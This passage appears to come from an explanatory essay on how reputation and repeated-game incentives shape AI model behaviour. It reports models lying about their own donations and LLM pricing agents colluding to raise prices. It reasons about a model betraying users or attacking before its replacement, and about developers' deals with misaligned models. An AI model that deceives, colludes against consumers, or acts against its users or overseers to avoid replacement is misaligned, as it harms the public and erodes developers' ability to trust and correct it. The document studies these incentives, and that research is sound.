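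None of this is needed if all copies want the same thing in the world and don't mind which of them achieves it. But sharing weights (the numbers that training adjusts) may not be enough to ensure that. Redwood Research points out in *Being honest with AIs* that a model with one prompt may not accept being represented by a model with the same weights and a very different prompt.

### Replacement by a successor

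Suppose honest work is worth 1 per day to a model, the developer will replace it in 180 days, and nothing after that has any value to it. A betrayal that gains 30 and ends all future work is worth less to the model now than continuing to work honestly, but it will be worth more during the last month. If users know the date, they have reason to stop trusting the model before that month begins, which gives it a reason to betray them earlier, and so on backwards, as in any game with a known last round.

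An unpredictable replacement date avoids this. If the chance of replacement is 1 in 180 every day, the expected value of the remaining work is always about 179, so the model never has a reason to take the 30, even on its last day. Replacement alone therefore doesn't remove concern for reputation, but it does when the date is known and close, or when the temptation is large compared with the time the model can expect to have left.

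Replacement also matters less to a model if its successor will pursue the same goals. If the developer plans to train those goals away, the model has more reason to act before it is replaced. In the earlier takeover example, the risk of replacement led the system to attack sooner.

Replacing owners preserved incentives in the earlier models of firms because customers couldn't see when a new owner took over. AI developers usually announce new models, so users can judge a new one partly by the developer's record. That gives the developer a reason to make its next model honest, but it doesn't give the current model a reason to be honest.

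### Language models in repeated games

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they are told that a game will be repeated. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Elif Akata and colleagues had three models play 144 two-player, two-option games for ten rounds each, and also tested them against simple hand-written strategies. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 switched permanently to defection after a single bad experience, which is close to the grim trigger strategy. This shows how GPT-4 treats a partner with a bad record, but it is little evidence of whether GPT-4 protects its own record.

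Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested that more directly. In their main game, a donor can pay 1 to give another player 5. The two never meet again, and the donor becomes a recipient in the next round. If nobody else learns what the donor did, donating never benefits the donor. In the version with gossip, the recipient posts a public message about the donor. Players can then choose to help only those with a good record, and donating is worthwhile if 5δ is at least 1, or δ is at least 0.2.

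The researchers told the models to maximize their own long-term payoff in a game with no end. The table shows how often the four reasoning models and two of the four chat models donated.

| Model | No gossip, δ = 0.99 | Gossip, δ = 0.99 | Gossip, δ = 0.5 | Gossip, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 97% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 36% | 4% |
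| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 65% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini (chat) | 36% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (chat) | 8% | 60% | 62% | 50% |

A visible record made a large difference to all six models. DeepSeek and o4-mini followed the theory almost exactly, donating when the discount factor δ was above 0.2 and almost never when it was below. GPT-4o mini donated regardless of δ. When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to donate even with gossip, as the theory predicts.

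When two players always defected and distorted the record by praising each other and falsely criticizing everyone else, most models still earned more than that pair because the models checked the gossip against their own experience. When donors could also report on their own conduct, the stronger reasoning models remained cooperative and honest, while some weaker models kept the money and claimed to have donated.

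Shi and colleagues measured honesty directly. They had groups of five copies of a model play ten rounds of a game. In each round, every copy wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. All five copies saw the results before the next round. The effect of repetition depended on both the game and the model.

| Model and game | Broken announcements in the first round | Later rounds |
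|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, splitting a restaurant bill | 100% | 6% in the second round, then 12–28% |
| GPT-5.2, contributing to a shared pool | 97–100% | 1% by the ninth round |
| GPT-5.2, splitting a restaurant bill | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| GPT-5.2, volunteering for a costly task | 10% | 33–38% by the fifth round |

Honesty increased in the first two cases, but the timing doesn't fit the reputation argument well. An agent that protects its reputation should be most careful at the start, when the most rounds remain. These models broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and became more honest after seeing the results, which looks more like learning from bad outcomes than foresight.

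A broken announcement isn't always harmful, either. In the restaurant game, diners who split the bill are each tempted to order an expensive meal. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98% of its announcements, mostly by announcing an expensive order and then choosing a cheap one. Its groups earned 2.99 per player, compared with 2 for GPT-5.2, whose copies all ordered expensive meals.

Repetition doesn't always encourage cooperation. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) describes a game among AI users, developers and regulators. Playing ten rounds brought GPT-4o closer to the behavior game theory predicts for a single round. Repetition affected Mistral Large less.

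### What prompted play shows about trained motives

In the gossip experiment, each model made only four decisions as a donor per game, so it could hardly have learned from experience that a good reputation is beneficial over hundreds of rounds. The models responded to a description of an endless game and an instruction to maximize their own payoff, and the reasoning models did so very competently. This shows that the reasoning models can work out when reputation matters, but not whether they would protect their own reputation without being told to maximize their payoff, or for what purpose.

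A model's written reasoning is also uncertain evidence of its strategy. Tran and Yu found that, as pricing agents, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and open-weight models did so in up to 16%. Only GPT-5.2 retaliated. The text can still influence what a model does. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) went back to earlier points in completed pricing games and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

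Training experiments are better evidence about motives because researchers change the incentive and observe what the model learns. Tran and Yu's result for patient and impatient credit is good evidence that reward can teach a model to act with the future in mind. But the result comes from a very small model in a simple market, and it doesn't show whether a leading model values its own continued use.

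### Why a model might not believe its developer

Developers who want to make deals with AI systems, such as the trades that Salib and Goldstein propose, also need those systems to trust them. A developer might offer a model something it wants in return for evidence that the model is misaligned. Redwood Research argues that the model would have good reason to doubt the offer, because developers control what it sees and remembers, and routinely test it with invented scenarios.

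Suppose a model loses 1 unit of value by confessing, whether or not the developer's offer is real, perhaps because the developer then withdraws the model. If the model thinks half of such offers are real, the promised payment must be worth more than 2 units to make confessing worthwhile. If it thinks one in a hundred is real, the payment must be worth more than 100. Making tests look exactly like real use helps a developer restrain a misaligned model, but it also prevents the model from telling whether an offer is real.

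Redwood Research considers invented scenarios too valuable for safety to give up. It tentatively proposes three policies that could work separately or together.

Under the first policy, developers would not lie about deals. They would list the situations where honest negotiation could matter most, such as compensating a model for revealing its goals, showing its full abilities in a test or doing safety research. They would be truthful in those situations and avoid inventing scenarios that closely resemble them. They could still present models with fake opportunities to seize power.

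Another option is an "honesty string", a fixed piece of text that a developer includes only in truthful messages. The developer would block it in ordinary users' inputs and train models to distrust imitations. Researchers could still invent any scenario in messages that omit it.

Developers could also promise to try to compensate a model later if helping them harms its interests, especially if the harm comes from their deceiving it. They would need to save the model's weights, and ideally its conversations, to work out what they owe. The promise would give a model a stake in what happens after it is replaced, unless it cares only about the next year. But if a model gave up an 80% chance of taking over the world, no company could pay it anything comparable.

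Each policy works only if the model believes that the developer follows it, and a model sees only the record it is shown. Redwood Research therefore suggests that companies make their commitments public. Future models' training data would then include years of discussion of these promises, which would be hard to fake. Even so, developers would have to choose between being free to test a model with every kind of lie, including fake deals, and having a model that can trust their offers.

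Developers have a mixed record on deals with AI models. Redwood Research objects to an experiment in the *Sleeper Agents* paper that resembled an offer of a deal, because the researchers did nothing in return even when the model confessed. Redwood considers a later experiment by Ryan Greenblatt a better precedent. Greenblatt offered Anthropic's Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment and kept the main promises, although the original prompt contained false statements about the setting.

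### Collusion between learning agents

The conditions that support honesty can also support cooperation that harms other people. Competing firms are supposed to undercut each other, and Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that some approaches to AI safety also rely on competition between AI systems.

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which pairs of simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market without communicating. Each program used Q-learning, which keeps a table of each action's estimated value in each situation. The actions were 15 possible prices, and the situations were the 225 combinations of prices the two firms could have charged in the previous period. The programs often tried random prices at first, but almost never did later.

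In the main experiment, the programs earned about 85% of the extra profit that full collusion would bring. To find out why neither undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their learned rules. The other program cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut first lost more from this reaction than it had gained. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. Reducing the discount factor to 0.35 lowered the extra profit to 16% of the full-collusion level, which fits the idea that the threat of later losses kept prices high.

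Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same reaction, but dispute the explanation. When they forced a program to raise its price, which helps its rival, the rival usually responded with the same price cut. In 914 pairs, the learned rules led back to the same prices from every possible starting point, so prices would have returned to their high level after any disturbance.

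They also calculated the best possible plan against each program's learned rule, instead of testing a single price cut. This would have raised profits by 17.5% on average, and by 10.4% in five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original study. The programs kept prices high because they had stopped experimenting before they found a profitable way to undercut. This is close to the self-confirming equilibrium described earlier, in which a false belief lasts because nobody tests it.

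The cooperation was also specific to each pair. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs and stopped them from learning further, the rise in price above the competitive level shrank by 80%. Changing partners may therefore break up collusion only temporarily, since Calvano and colleagues found that programs that kept learning partly restored it.

Language models reach high prices much faster. Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 agents the same kind of market and told them to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. Over 300 periods, prices settled above the competitive level, though less far above it when the prompt mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Fish and colleagues later found similar results with GPT-5.2.

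Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that such collusion depends heavily on who is competing. Their agents used DeepSeek-R1, and the prompt specified how far ahead each should look.

| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
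| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Mixing a larger model with a smaller one made little difference, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed.

High prices alone don't show that an agent would be punished for undercutting its rival. Tran and Yu tested for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price, and comparing its rival's response with what happened in the original. Of the nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. They also found that a short-sighted agent could produce the statistical link between rivals' prices that Fish and colleagues had interpreted as a sign of punishment.

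Their trained models earned similar profits whether or not they had an incentive to keep cooperating, and only a forced price cut revealed the difference. One model had learned to keep its price high against a rival that copied it. Paired with its own copy, it earned 1.50 times the competitive profit. But neither copy reacted to a cut, so a 10% cut would have been profitable, and the pair had simply never tried to cheat. Another version had learned to match price cuts by training against a rival that often cheated. Paired with its own copy, it earned 1.49 times the competitive profit, and a 10% cut lost money in four of nine training runs.

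Penalties can reduce the gain from collusion whether or not the agents punish each other. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) distinguishes fixed fines from damages that grow with the overcharge. If a firm expects the same fixed fine whether it overcharges by 5% or by 20%, the fine gives its pricing agent no reason to choose the lower price.
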